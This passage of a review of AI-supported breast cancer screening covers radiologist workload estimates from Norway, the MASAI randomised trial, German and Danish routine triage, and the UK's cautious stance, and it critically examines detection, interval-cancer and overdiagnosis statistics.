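Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the saving for Norway's national programme. In 2024 its 16 centres screened 247,122 women, and two radiologists read each mammogram. According to the records, a reading took 41 seconds on average, with a median of 25. The researchers assumed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work.

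All the screen reading in Norway took 6.5 person-years of radiologists' time, out of 70.7 full-time positions. Replacing one reader would save about 3.3 person-years and reduce screen reading from 9% of the radiologists' total work to 4.5%. If each reading takes 30 seconds and the year has more working days, the total falls to between 2.6 and 3.0 person-years, and the saving to at most 1.5. Hovda and colleagues call the effect on total workload low to moderate and suggest that the software's main benefit might be better detection.

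They also allowed five minutes for a consensus discussion with an average of 2.5 radiologists, and an hour of one radiologist's time for each woman recalled. One consensus discussion therefore takes as much radiologist time as 12.5 readings, and one recall as much as 60. The table applies these allowances to ScreenTrustCAD's results, scaled to 100,000 women, to estimate the hours saved in Stockholm.

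| Radiologist hours per 100,000 women | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reading | 3,333 | 1,667 |
| Consensus discussions | 1,538 | 1,864 |
| Assessing recalled women | 2,931 | 2,800 |
| Total | 7,803 | 6,330 |

Halving the readings reduces the total time spent on screening by about 19%. The extra consensus discussions take up a fifth of the time saved on reading, though the lower recall rate offsets part of this. The percentage is almost the same with the shorter reading and consensus times recorded by the Norwegian programme.

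Excluding the assessment of recalled women, the reduction is 28%, fairly close to what others have reported. Dembrower's hospital reported a 36% fall in overall reading time, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of Google's software, estimated 32% from a simulation in which the software replaced the second reader.

The saving is sensitive to the recall rate. In Norway, 3.2% of screened women were recalled in 2024. Hovda and colleagues calculate that an increase to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of assessment, more than the 3.3 saved on reading. On their assumptions, the saving disappears at a recall rate of just under 5%. Stockholm avoided this problem because its recalls fell, but a hospital with a lower operating point or a less strict consensus panel might not.

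The Norwegian estimate also leaves out the work of validating the software locally, connecting it to the hospital's systems and monitoring its performance. Hovda and colleagues point out that this work often requires radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff who are already in short supply, and that the hospital must also pay for licences and hardware.

In Stockholm, mammograms were waiting for a second radiologist to read them, so replacing that radiologist with AI could clear the queue even if the department's total work fell only slightly. The benefit will vary between hospitals. Screen reading took 5% of radiologists' time at one Norwegian centre and 21% at another, which had only two radiologist positions. Replacing one of the two readers would free about 2.5% of radiologists' time at the first centre and about 10% at the second, minus any time spent checking the software.

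## MASAI: the randomised trial that gave low-risk mammograms one reader

Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to two groups and counted the cancers that appeared in each over the next two years. This allowed them to compare interval cancers, which was not possible in ScreenTrustCAD. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the trial, which enrolled 105,934 women between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022 at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had ordinary double reading without AI.

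The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), lists no exclusion criteria for women eligible for screening, and women took part unless they opted out. The women and the nurses who took the mammograms did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did.

### How the software divided the readings

The software was Transpara 1.7, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis*, each score covers roughly a tenth of the examinations in a screening population, and more than 85% of the cancers are in examinations that score 10.

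In MASAI, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Under the trial's plan, radiologists were also to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

The software also served as decision support. Radiologists in the AI group saw the score, along with marks on suspicious calcifications and masses. Each marked region had its own score from 1 to 98, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026). The 16 radiologists still made every recall decision. A flag in ScreenTrustCAD triggered a consensus discussion, but a lone reader in MASAI could dismiss a mark without one, as with the older CAD programs.

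The MASAI researchers kept a second radiologist for the tenth of mammograms most likely to show cancer and used one for the rest. Replacing one of two readers with AI, as in Stockholm, also removes the second radiologist from the most suspicious mammograms.

Radiologists in MASAI, unlike those in ScreenTrustCAD, could tell from a score of 9 or lower that no colleague would read the mammogram, so the trial recorded how people perform when they are the only reader. They also knew that the software had rated the mammogram less suspicious, which may have made some of them look less carefully.

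### More cancers from fewer readings

In 2023, Lång's team published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports its results. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 with double reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the researchers presented the result as evidence that detection had not fallen. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. AI support cut the number of screen readings by 44.3%.

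*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection for all the women. The false positives in the table are the recalled women who did not have cancer.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
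| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04 to 1.48) |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03 to 2.19) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |

The increase in detection was now statistically significant, and false alarms barely increased. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers. About 30% of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 26% under double reading.

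Most of the additional invasive cancers were small. The AI group had 58 more tumours of 2 cm or less, and 46 more that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Of the 23 additional in situ cancers, 12 were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade.

Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. As in Stockholm, the saving in working time was smaller. If each reading and assessment took the time allowed in Norway, the AI group's radiologists spent about 807 fewer hours on reading and 83 more on assessment, which cut their total time on the two tasks by about 25%. This estimate assumes that a mammogram with AI marks takes no longer to read than one without.

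### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. A method that saves nearly half the readings might be worth having even if it is slightly worse, so the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. With double reading, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer. A 20% increase would bring that to 2.11 per 1,000, or one more case for about every 2,800 women screened.

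Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026) that the AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000) and the double-reading group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

The AI group met the trial's margin because the whole interval lies below 1.20. Double reading would be expected to leave about 93 interval cancers in a group of that size, and the data are compatible with anything from about 61 to 110 with AI. The result was close, since on a standard approximation two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, above the margin. A large increase in interval cancers is unlikely, since the best estimate is that AI reduces them, but the trial does not rule out an increase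 of 10% or 15%.

### The announced 12% reduction

A ratio of 0.88 is a 12% reduction, the figure that made the headlines. The Lancet's press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), credits AI with 12% fewer diagnoses in the years after screening. The same figure appears in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and in *MASAI RCT* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software.

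The trial does not establish this reduction, because the confidence interval includes 1 (no difference) and extends to an 18% increase. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

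The registration separately required the interval cancer rate to be "statistically and clinically significantly lower" before AI could be called superior. The trial did not meet this condition. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that their study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A trial would need about 580,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

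Commentators disagree about the 12% reduction in interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrongly refers to "significant decreases". Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, treats the reduction as real and clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). An expert panel calls it nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. By April 2026 the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, had become more careful, calling the reduction "descriptive" in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026).

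The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. Luminal A tumours usually grow slowly and respond to hormone treatment, so doctors worry more about other types. The ratios and intervals in the table's last three rows are approximations calculated from the published counts.

| Interval cancers | AI-supported screening | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
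| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) |
| Stage T2 or higher (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.21) |
| Invasive, not luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49 to 1.08) |

Every difference favours AI, and every interval includes 1. The rows are not independent evidence, because one tumour can be invasive, large and of an aggressive type. Individual types involve even fewer women. For example, there were 12 triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target, with AI and 16 with double reading. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and they are best treated as hypotheses for a larger study to test.

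### Sensitivity, overdiagnosis and deaths

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than with double reading (73.8%; p = 0.031), but the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tissue can hide a tumour, Hall reports sensitivities of 71.1% with AI and 60% with double reading.

The researchers calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. By this definition, finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if just as many interval cancers follow. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the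 extra detections.

Those extra detections could include overdiagnosis. Randomisation should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses in total, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but it had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ask that any method that raises detection also reduce interval cancers by a matching amount, and this reduction was far smaller. Some of the 65 additional cancers are probably slow-growing ones that double reading would find at a later screen, and some may be overdiagnosed.

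*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that real benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This argument is weak, since overdiagnosed cancers would often look like that too. The additional high-grade in situ cancers are better evidence of benefit, as are the 21 additional invasive cancers that were not luminal A.

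Norwegian data also make earlier detection plausible. AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers* describes a study that ran the same version of Transpara on women's earlier mammograms. For 38.3% of the cancers that radiologists later found at screening, the mammogram from the previous round had scored 10. About a tenth of all mammograms score 10, so a radiologist would not have recalled all those women, but the software could have drawn attention to some of the cancers sooner.

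The next screening round should help separate the two explanations. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group at the next screen, and the difference in total diagnoses should shrink. If it mainly led to overdiagnosis, the difference should persist. According to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång's team plans to study that round and the longer-term incidence of advanced cancers.

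MASAI also cannot show whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. Sánchez notes that breast cancer mortality was not an endpoint in any of the trial's three analyses. A mortality trial would take many years, and the software might be obsolete before it ended. Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. MASAI's result can therefore be used to argue that AI is unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but not that it saves lives, since the trial did not establish a fall in interval cancers.

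### Triage and decision support tested together

The AI group differed from the control group in two main ways. Most women's mammograms had one reader instead of two, and every radiologist saw the software's scores and marks. The marks may have helped radiologists find many more cancers, while they may have missed a few without a second reading, but the trial measured only the net effect. The instruction to recall women with the top 1% of scores by default may also have contributed to that effect.

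Evidence from Korea suggests that decision support accounts for part of the gain. Korea's national programme uses a single reader, and the prospective AI-STREAM study found 13.8% higher detection with AI support (5.70 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.01). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools this study with MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies had different research questions. AI-STREAM was not randomised, so it can't establish how much of MASAI's 29% gain came from the AI's marks.

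This hardly matters to a programme that adopts the whole MASAI procedure, which the trial tested as a unit, but it matters more to one that wants only part of it. A hospital that used the scores to assign readers but hid the marks from them could lose the extra detections and still give up the second readings. MASAI also had no third group in which two radiologists with AI support read every mammogram, the arrangement the European Commission's guideline group prefers. Such a group might have found even more cancers, though without the saving in readings.

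When the final results appeared, the team was already running Transpara on the control group's mammograms. Lång told Allegretto that this would let them compare the two groups within each range of scores. They want to know whether AI reduces false positives among low-scoring mammograms and missed cancers among high-scoring ones.

### Cancers among the mammograms read once

In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, so the cancers in this group matter most for judging the triage. Norwegian screening data give an idea of how many there might be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that Transpara 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. The remaining 12.9% and 55.0% scored 1 to 9.

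If the same shares applied to MASAI's AI group, about 44 of the 338 cancers found at screening and about 45 of the 82 interval cancers were in women whose mammograms had one reader. Single readers would then have found about half of the cancers diagnosed in these roughly 47,700 women. Among women whose mammograms scored 10, the two readers would have found almost nine in ten.

A second reader would not have found all of the other half. According to The Lancet's press release, radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram, which would be 9 to 14 of the 45. Even two readers would miss some of those. In the English records, the second reader alone flagged 8.9% of the cancers detected. At that rate, a second reading of the low-scoring mammograms would have added about four cancers. The number could be higher if low-scoring cancers are harder to see and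 readers therefore disagree about them more often. Still, the likely loss is small compared with the 76 additional cancers detected in the AI group overall.

ScreenPoint Medical estimates that more than 99.8% of the women whom Transpara rated as low risk in MASAI did not have cancer. This is less impressive than it sounds because cancer is rare in any screening population. Clearing every woman in the AI group without reading any mammograms would have been correct for 99.2% of them. The company's figure is also consistent with up to two cancers per 1,000 low-risk women.

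The one remaining reader is an important safeguard for women with low-risk mammograms. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, the 53% of mammograms that scored 5 or lower included seven cancers, six of which a panel of radiologists judged to be clearly visible. In MASAI, one reader would still have examined such mammograms, though with the low score displayed.

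The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. With only 82 cases, even a full review could reveal little about how often the software gives an obvious cancer a low score and the only radiologist agrees, because this is rare.

### One product in one country

MASAI tested one version of one product, with one type of mammography machine, at four sites in Sweden. It covered a single screening round and did not record race or ethnicity. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience, so less experienced readers might do worse when reading alone with the software, especially if they defer to it.

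Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh answers part of this objection in her interview with Hall, pointing out that other researchers have validated Transpara in many populations and on other equipment. Those studies can show that the score separates cancers from normal mammograms elsewhere, but not how radiologists elsewhere would act on it when they are the only reader.

The screening interval also limits where the result applies. Women at the Swedish sites return after 18 months to two years, and the researchers followed them for two years. Women in England are screened every three years, so MASAI provides no data on the cancers that would appear in the third year.

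In the United States, mammograms usually have only one reader. ScreenPoint Medical concedes that software would do little for workflow there unless it judged some mammograms normal without a human reading them. The FDA has not cleared Transpara for that use.

The software has also changed since the trial. In the Norwegian data, version 2.1 scored 93.5% of cancers found at screening as 10, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed about the same. With the newer version, more of the cancers that radiologists can find would go to two readers. This is probably an improvement, but MASAI's results on interval cancers come from the older version, so a programme that updates its software needs to check that they still hold.

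Lång said in Lund University's announcement that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening. She described the technical hurdle as low, since a hospital mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. In the Lancet's press release, however, she also called for continuous monitoring, and Gommers stressed that the method still needs at least one radiologist for every mammogram. Further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, while some programmes in Germany and Denmark have introduced AI triage without randomising women.

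## Germany and Denmark: AI triage in routine mammography screening

In 2021, the year MASAI began, screening services in Germany and the Capital Region of Denmark started using AI in routine work. In Germany, two radiologists still read every mammogram, while the software labelled some as normal and issued warnings about others. The Danish service gave most mammograms a single reader. Both services reported finding more cancers, but because women were not assigned to groups at random, it is harder to tell how much of the increase came from the software.

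### The German "normal" label and safety net

The German study, PRAIM, ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, whose mammograms 119 radiologists read. The sites used Vara MG, viewing software from the German company Vara, which employs some of the paper's authors.

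Vara MG contains two AI models. One labels the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total, as "normal". The other picks out the 1.5% it rates most suspicious. The software shows radiologists nothing about the rest.

The "normal" label appears in the worklist before the radiologist reads the images, and a separate tab lets the radiologist go through all the "normal" examinations one after another. The warning, which the researchers call the safety net, appears only after the radiologist clears an examination that the software rates as highly suspicious. It outlines the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can then change the decision or dismiss the warning.

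PRAIM left the rest of German double reading unchanged. Two radiologists still read every examination, and any that either found suspicious still went to a consensus conference.

### Detection and recall in PRAIM

Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual one. The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the AI viewer. This group had 260,739 women, but both radiologists had used the AI viewer for only 107,769 of them. The control group was the 201,079 women for whom neither radiologist had used it.

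| Result | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, as counted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower, a difference that chance could explain. Before adjustment, detection was about 8% higher and recalls were 16% higher. The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the adjustment.

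### Why the researchers had to adjust the figures

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the others. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program. Because of this switching, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" label, compared with 53.3% in the control group, which made cancer look rarer in the AI group.

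Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis plan. They tried several methods on simulated data and chose overlap weighting. This method first estimates the probability, e, that a given pair of radiologists would use the AI viewer for an examination, depending on whether the software had labelled it normal. It then gives each examination in the AI group a weight of 1 − e and each one in the control group a weight of e.

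For example, a pair of radiologists might use the AI viewer for 80 of 100 "normal" examinations and 40 of 100 others. The "normal" examinations count as 80 × 0.2 = 16 in the AI group and 20 × 0.8 = 16 in the control group. The others count as 40 × 0.6 = 24 and 60 × 0.4 = 24, so both groups have the same mix of "normal" and other examinations. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI viewer have little influence on the result.

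Correcting the share of "normal" examinations would by itself have raised the AI group's recall rate. The rate fell instead, probably because the radiologists who used the AI viewer most also recalled more women in general.

The result did not change when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, and it rose slightly, to 19.0%, when they adjusted for each radiologist separately. They also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. This should have shown no effect, and it gave a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from 9.9% lower to 11.6% higher. The small difference is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough that a modest bias could remain.

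The adjustment may have left some bias because it used only two categories, "normal" and everything else. Among the examinations without a "normal" label, the software rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. If a given radiologist was more likely to use the AI viewer for the most suspicious of these examinations, the adjusted figures would exaggerate the benefit. If the difference only reflects which sites and radiologists used the viewer, the adjustment already accounts for it.

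### Cancers found through the safety net

In the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious. It showed alerts for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of the cancers found in the group.

Older CAD programs produced about 400 false marks for every true one, whereas radiologists here saw about 11 alerts for each cancer found. Alerts this rare are easier to take seriously. Radiologists found one cancer through these alerts for about every 1,280 women, almost the same rate as the second human reader added in the English records.

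Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That claim may be too strong, because in most of the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other may already have flagged some of the cancers, and those would have gone to a consensus conference anyway. The published counts do not show how often this happened.

The types of cancer also suggest that the safety net explains only part of the increase in detection. After adjustment, radiologists found 1.4 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. They found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. The safety net accounted for 61 in situ cases, or about 0.2 per 1,000, which is less than half of the increase in in situ cases. Radiologists may have looked more closely at examinations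 without a "normal" label, or the two groups may still have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

The increase in in situ disease may also partly reflect overdiagnosis. About 60% of PRAIM's additional cancers were in situ, compared with 30% in MASAI. Among invasive cancers, detection of grade 1, the slowest-growing type, rose by 30%, while detection of grade 3, the most aggressive, fell by 29%. Both differences were only just statistically significant. The most obvious way the software could have reduced detection of aggressive cancers is by leading radiologists to miss some in examinations it labelled normal. Chance or remaining differences between the groups could also explain the fall.

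Data on interval cancers would help to answer this, but the 2025 paper does not include them, and they are left to a follow-up two to three years after screening. The researchers also want to follow the roughly 1,150 women whose alerts radiologists dismissed. If many of them later turn out to have had cancer, radiologists were too quick to overrule the software. The follow-up results will cover several software versions because Vara updated the AI models three times during the study.

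### One reader for low scores in Denmark

The Capital Region of Denmark invites about 220,000 women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. It introduced AI on 18 November 2021 because it was short of breast radiologists. In the talk *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, programme head Vejborg (2026) describes the aim as reducing radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable.

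The region uses Transpara and started with version 1.7, which MASAI also used. One senior radiologist reads the mammograms with low scores, and two read the rest with help from the software's marks. At first a low score meant 5 or less out of 10, and from May 2022 it meant 7 or less. MASAI used a single reader for scores up to 9, so the Danish design was more cautious. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, radiologists settle any disagreement, including one between a radiologist and the software.

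The programme had earlier simulated a more automated design on 114,421 past examinations. The software cleared women with the lowest scores without a human reading and automatically recalled those with the highest. Estimated sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for two radiologists, and false positives fell by a quarter. The region nevertheless had a radiologist read every mammogram and did not introduce automatic recall.

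In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened in about the year before the change with those screened in the 11 months after it.

| Result | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
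| Invasive cancers of 1 cm or less | 36.6% | 44.9% |
| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |

The number of readings fell by 33.5%, or about 39,000. The fall in recalls also saved time. Vejborg estimates that assessing one recalled woman takes as long as 30 to 50 readings. If the recall rate had stayed at 3.09%, radiologists would have had to assess about 370 more women, which by this estimate would have taken as long as 11,000 to 18,000 readings.

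Small invasive cancers made up a larger share of the total, but the share that had not spread to the lymph nodes did not change significantly. About half of the additional cancers per 1,000 women were in situ.

### The trouble with comparing before and after

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. In the Capital Region, the median time since a woman's previous screening rose from 845 days before AI to 993 days with it, which gave cancers about five more months to develop. The interval and cancer detection both rose by 18%. If cancers build up steadily between screens, the longer interval could explain nearly all of the increase in detection.

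Vejborg gives detection rates for women with similar intervals, which partly answers this objection. Among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 before AI and 9.6 with it, a statistically significant difference. But these waits were among the longer ones in the first period and the shorter ones in the second, so the women may not have been typical of either period.

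About three-quarters of the women screened with AI had waited longer than that, and their detection rate was 7.7 per 1,000. Before AI was introduced, too few women had waited that long for a useful comparison. Detection in that period did not rise with the length of the wait, which suggests the delay does not explain the whole difference, but the estimate of 18% is probably too high.

Much of the fall in recalls may also be a return to normal after an unusual year. Vejborg reports that 2.5% of women were recalled for further tests in the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020, when AI was not in use. The rate rose to 3.09% in the period that Lauritzen and colleagues used as their baseline, then fell to 2.46% with AI.

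It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Denmark's national figures for 2018 to 2020 imply that about a quarter of recalled women had cancer, compared with a third in the Capital Region when AI was in use. The recall rate also fell further, from 2.72% to 2.29%, after the region raised the threshold for single reading in May 2022.

The first results included some women with only 180 days of follow-up. In an editorial summarised in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald argue that this is too short to judge missed cancers and warn that higher detection may not mean fewer interval cancers.

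*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds that cancer detection rose by an average of 22% in five non-randomised studies, including the Danish and German ones, and by 13% in the three with randomised or paired designs. The ranges overlap, and the studies used AI in different ways, so this does not prove that weaker designs exaggerate the benefit.

### Interval cancers after two years in Denmark

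A later abstract from Lauritzen covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI, and includes interval cancers over two years. Cancer detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000, and readings fell by 36%. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, and the interval cancer ratio fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. Both changes only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

The interval cancer ratio is the share of all cancers that appeared between screens, and sensitivity is the share found at screening, so the two add up to 100% in each period. As in MASAI, extra detections at screening improve both figures even if the number of interval cancers does not fall.

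The rate of interval cancers per woman screened seems to have stayed the same with AI, based on a rough calculation from the published figures. Before AI, screening found 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women, which was 69.7% of a total of 9.3, leaving 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000. With AI, it found 7.8 per 1,000, which was 73.3% of a total of 10.6, again leaving 2.8.

This is still a good result for a service that wanted to save work without lowering quality. Readings fell by over a third with no visible rise in interval cancers, which fits MASAI, where Gommers and colleagues ruled out an increase of 20%. But the result only weakly supports the abstract's conclusion that AI improves screening by detecting cancer earlier. If most of the extra 1.3 cancers per 1,000 would soon have caused symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen.

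Cancers found with AI were more often of the slow-growing luminal A type. The abstract presents this as favourable, and such cancers are easier to treat, but they are also more likely to be overdiagnosed. The comparison is still between two periods and does not separate the effects of single reading and the software's marks. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases* reports that the Danish researchers planned to study the two effects separately.

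### Software checking people, and people checking software

With the German safety net, the software checks a decision that a radiologist has already made without its help, so the two opinions are independent. A wrong alert leads at most to a second look and perhaps an unnecessary recall. The "normal" label reverses the order, so the radiologist who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes sees its opinion before deciding. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. The same bias could lead radiologists to miss cancers.

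Radiologists caught some of these mistakes. They found 20 cancers (0.13 per 1,000) among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had labelled normal. The software also assessed the control group's examinations, but the standard viewer did not show the label. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers (0.23 per 1,000) among the 107,164 examinations labelled normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group instead of 20.

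We would expect this pattern if the label made radiologists less careful, but the evidence is weak. With only 45 cancers, chance could only just produce a difference this large, and the counts are not adjusted for differences between radiologists. A radiologist who noticed a lesion in a "normal" examination might also have switched to the usual viewer to study it. Radiologists recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" examinations in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), but they should have recalled fewer if they trusted the label too much. Even if the label did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts.

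Radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on "normal" examinations, compared with 30 on those without a label and 99 on those with an alert. Some of the difference is reasonable, because clear images are quicker to read. But a radiologist working through the "normal" list would see about 7,700 examinations for each cancer found, which makes it hard to stay alert.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The loss in detection looks small because radiologists had found only 20 cancers in those examinations. The estimate leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The safety net would not normally catch these either, because it warns only about examinations the software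 flags as suspicious.

In Denmark, the radiologists could compare mammograms with earlier ones, but the software could not. By the end of 2022, 53,438 low-scoring mammograms had each been read by one radiologist, leading to 215 recalls and 14 cancer diagnoses, according to Vejborg. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous screening. Vara's software uses earlier images when they are available. This may be one reason its "normal" examinations yielded half as many cancers per 1,000 as Denmark's low-scoring ones, although the two programmes also used different thresholds and screened different populations of women.

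A service could keep the radiologist's reading independent by hiding the "normal" label until afterward, as the safety net already does with its alerts. But it would lose the separate worklist, and probably much of the time the label saves.

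## The United Kingdom: replacement tested through arbitration, and the EDITH trial

Unlike Germany and Denmark, Britain does not use AI for routine reading in breast screening, and its programme's rules still require two human readers for every mammogram. Two British papers published in March 2026 reported tests of AI as a replacement for one reader on old mammograms, and a third reported its use as an extra reader on new ones. EDITH, a randomised trial planned for 660,000 women, began recruiting in November 2026.

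### The National Screening Committee's position

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in all four UK countries on screening, including major changes to existing programmes. To prepare for proposals to use AI on mammograms, it commissioned a review from the University of Warwick. *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022) included ten studies from a search covering publications from January 2010 to September 2020. Seven studies measured accuracy and eight examined effects on the screening programme; five did both.

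None of the seven accuracy studies used British mammograms or tested the software in a working screening service, and the reviewers judged all seven to be at high risk of bias. Some studies set the software's operating point using the same images they tested it on. In others, radiologists read selected sets of images under laboratory conditions, where they may not read as they do at work. The only evidence on how AI would affect the programme came from simulations, which suggested that AI could save work but relied on assumptions that nobody had reliably measured in practice.

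In 2021 the UK National Screening Committee decided not to recommend AI for the breast screening programme. Its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) explains that AI might reduce missed cancers, recalls and workload but might also increase any of them, and that no study had shown how human readers would behave alongside it.

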